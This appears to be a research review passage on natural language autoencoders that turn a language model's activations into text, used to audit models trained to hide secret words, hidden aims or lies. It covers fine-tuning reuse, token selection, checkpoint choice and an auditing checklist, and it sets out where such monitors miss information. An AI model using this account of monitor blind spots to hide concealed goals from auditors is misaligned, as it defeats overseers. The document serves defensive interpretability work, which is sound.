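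Developers can often reuse an NLA after fine-tuning its target model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found little loss of FVE on lightly fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and two Gemma 3 models. But FVE fell by 0.24 to 0.39 for Llama 3.3 70B on prompts related to its fine-tuning, and the Qwen NLA was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens. The team also subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and had the verbalizer describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models trained to hide one. In a harder test, an agent used the descriptions to identify what models had learned from fine-tuning on risky or harmful advice. It scored 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.55 for the best method and 1.80 for an agent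 that could only question the models.

Auditors can also describe fewer tokens. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* tests ways of choosing them on 4.7 million descriptions about hidden attacks, lies and secrets. A simple ranker that used only each token's position in the chat format usually beat signals from the model. Success meant getting at least one relevant description. On three of four datasets, describing the top 5% of tokens kept at least 95.8% of the success rate from describing every token. On the fourth, about lying, it kept 81%. Relevant descriptions can still be false, and checking whether a claim recurs at nearby tokens requires describing more tokens.

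### What changes as training continues

Bazzani and Mossing built tests to track NLAs for Qwen3-8B through 500 steps of reinforcement learning. Three of the tests concern facts about a text's author: a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. Qwen usually answered these questions more accurately from descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than from the text. This advantage is smaller when a stronger model reads the text, because Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

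Another test uses 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marks the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong one in the last. If Qwen answers the last question wrongly, a judge decides from the description whether the square caused the mistake. The researchers check the judge's decision by asking Qwen the question again without the misleading square. Other tests check whether the descriptions reveal a secret word, a method for solving a mathematics problem, or a concept that the researchers injected into the activations.

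The team trained 12 NLAs, three with each of four designs. Every test score improved dramatically in the first 100 steps. The reconstruction reward continued to rise after that, but the scores went in different directions:

| Test | After step 100 |
|---|---|
| Secret word | Kept improving for most of training |
| Injected concept | Kept improving for most of training |
| Method for a mathematics problem | Declined |
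| Period of a book | Declined |
| Effect of a misleading hint | Little change |
| Blogger's age | Little change |

Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why useful information may fail to appear in descriptions.

The scores for hints and bloggers' ages hardly responded to more training or design changes, possibly because the activations lack the necessary information. Even Opus finds a blogger's age harder to infer from the text than a book's period or a writer's native language, so Qwen's activations may contain little about age. For hints, the team cites CHIVE as evidence that activations may carry little information about what a model would do under other conditions. This is less convincing because Denamganaï successfully probed a related model for the effect of hints.

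Descriptions in this study have at most 150 tokens, so new content has to replace something. If quoting the last phrase improves reconstruction more than naming a mathematical method, training will tend to replace the method's name with the quotation. This would explain why a score can fall while the reward rises.

The verbalizer may still be learning to report it. This fits the tests for secret words and injected concepts, where longer or better training could improve results further.

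When a description leaves out information, the right response depends on the reason. If the information is missing from the activation, developers need to read another layer or token, or use another method. If the reward doesn't favour including it, they should stop training earlier or change the reward. If the verbalizer is still learning, they should continue training. Developers can rule out the first explanation if a probe finds the information in the activation.

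### Giving the verbalizer more to read

Bazzani and Mossing also changed what the verbalizer receives. The standard NLA is trained only on activations from layer 24, but for six secret words it did better when given an activation from an earlier layer. So they trained a version that receives 28 vectors, one from each layer from 8 to 35, and still has to rebuild only layer 24. This version was better at finding those six words and at finding concepts injected at layer 12, and it did about as well or better on the other tests.

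A further version adds a summary z of everything before the current token:

z = Σ wₛ · V hₛ, with wₛ proportional to exp(τ · cos(h, K hₛ))

Here h is the current activation at layer 24, each hₛ is an earlier one, V and K are learned matrices, and τ is a learned number. The weights wₛ add up to 1. If τ is 5, an earlier activation with a cosine of 0.8 gets about 20 times as much weight as one with a cosine of 0.2. This summary improved results on the test of books' periods but made little difference elsewhere.

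To reduce the number of descriptions needed for long transcripts, the team trained another version that can describe the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations. Averaging over 64 tokens means a 10,000-token transcript needs 157 descriptions instead of 10,000. This heavily dilutes a concept present at only one of the 64 tokens, but makes a concept present at all 64 clearer because unrelated content averages out. Secret words, which appeared mainly at the start of the assistant's turn, became harder to find as the window widened. Signs that Qwen had made up a fact became easier to find until the window extended beyond the made-up passage.

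Giving the verbalizer 12 separate activations in a row made it copy longer passages from the text. Its longest quotations averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of text reached an FVE of 0.64, and this NLA reached about 0.8, so most of its FVE could come from copying. Its test scores weren't much worse, but FVE alone would not have shown this copying.

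The team's preferred design uses many layers and the summary, and ends with a short training phase that rewards accurate claims. It beat the standard NLA on most tests, but not on those involving hints or bloggers' ages.

### Choosing a checkpoint

The best time to stop training depends on what the descriptions will be used for. In these runs, an auditor looking for secret words would want a late checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), while one looking for mathematical methods would want an earlier one. Developers who need to do both could keep both copies.

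The 100 steps here covered 25,600 activations and about 205,000 descriptions, and the timing would change with another model or batch size. Instead of copying that figure, people training their own model can save a checkpoint every 50 steps, for example, and score each one on tasks that resemble the intended use. Some of the differences between checkpoints will be luck, so they should train more than once if they have enough compute, and confirm their choice on tasks they didn't use to make it.

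FVE is a poor guide to which checkpoint or NLA is more useful. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than the two Haiku NLAs throughout training but did best on four of Anthropic's five tests, though this isn't a clean comparison because the targets differ. In the hidden-aim experiment, references to reward models generally became more common during training, but they also spiked about halfway through, for reasons the team doesn't understand. Choosing a checkpoint by its FVE would have missed that peak.

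FVE is still useful for finding failures. If it collapses, something has gone wrong in training. If it is below zero on a set of similar texts, as with the soup problem, auditors shouldn't rely on the descriptions to capture the small differences between those texts.

### A checklist for a trained verbalizer

1. Give a strong model the transcript without the descriptions, and measure how much the descriptions add.
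2. Train a linear probe for any question that has labelled examples. If it does much better, use it.
3. Measure FVE on the kind of text you will audit, including sets of texts that differ only in a detail.
4. Count false claims separately for themes, names and details.
5. Paraphrase the descriptions and check that the reconstructor can still use them.
6. Run the verbalizer on models that lack the secret or aim you are looking for, to find out how often it reports one anyway.
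7. Test claims about causes by editing the prompt or steering the model, and compare the effect with that of an unrelated edit.
8. Choose the checkpoint on one set of tasks and report its results on another.
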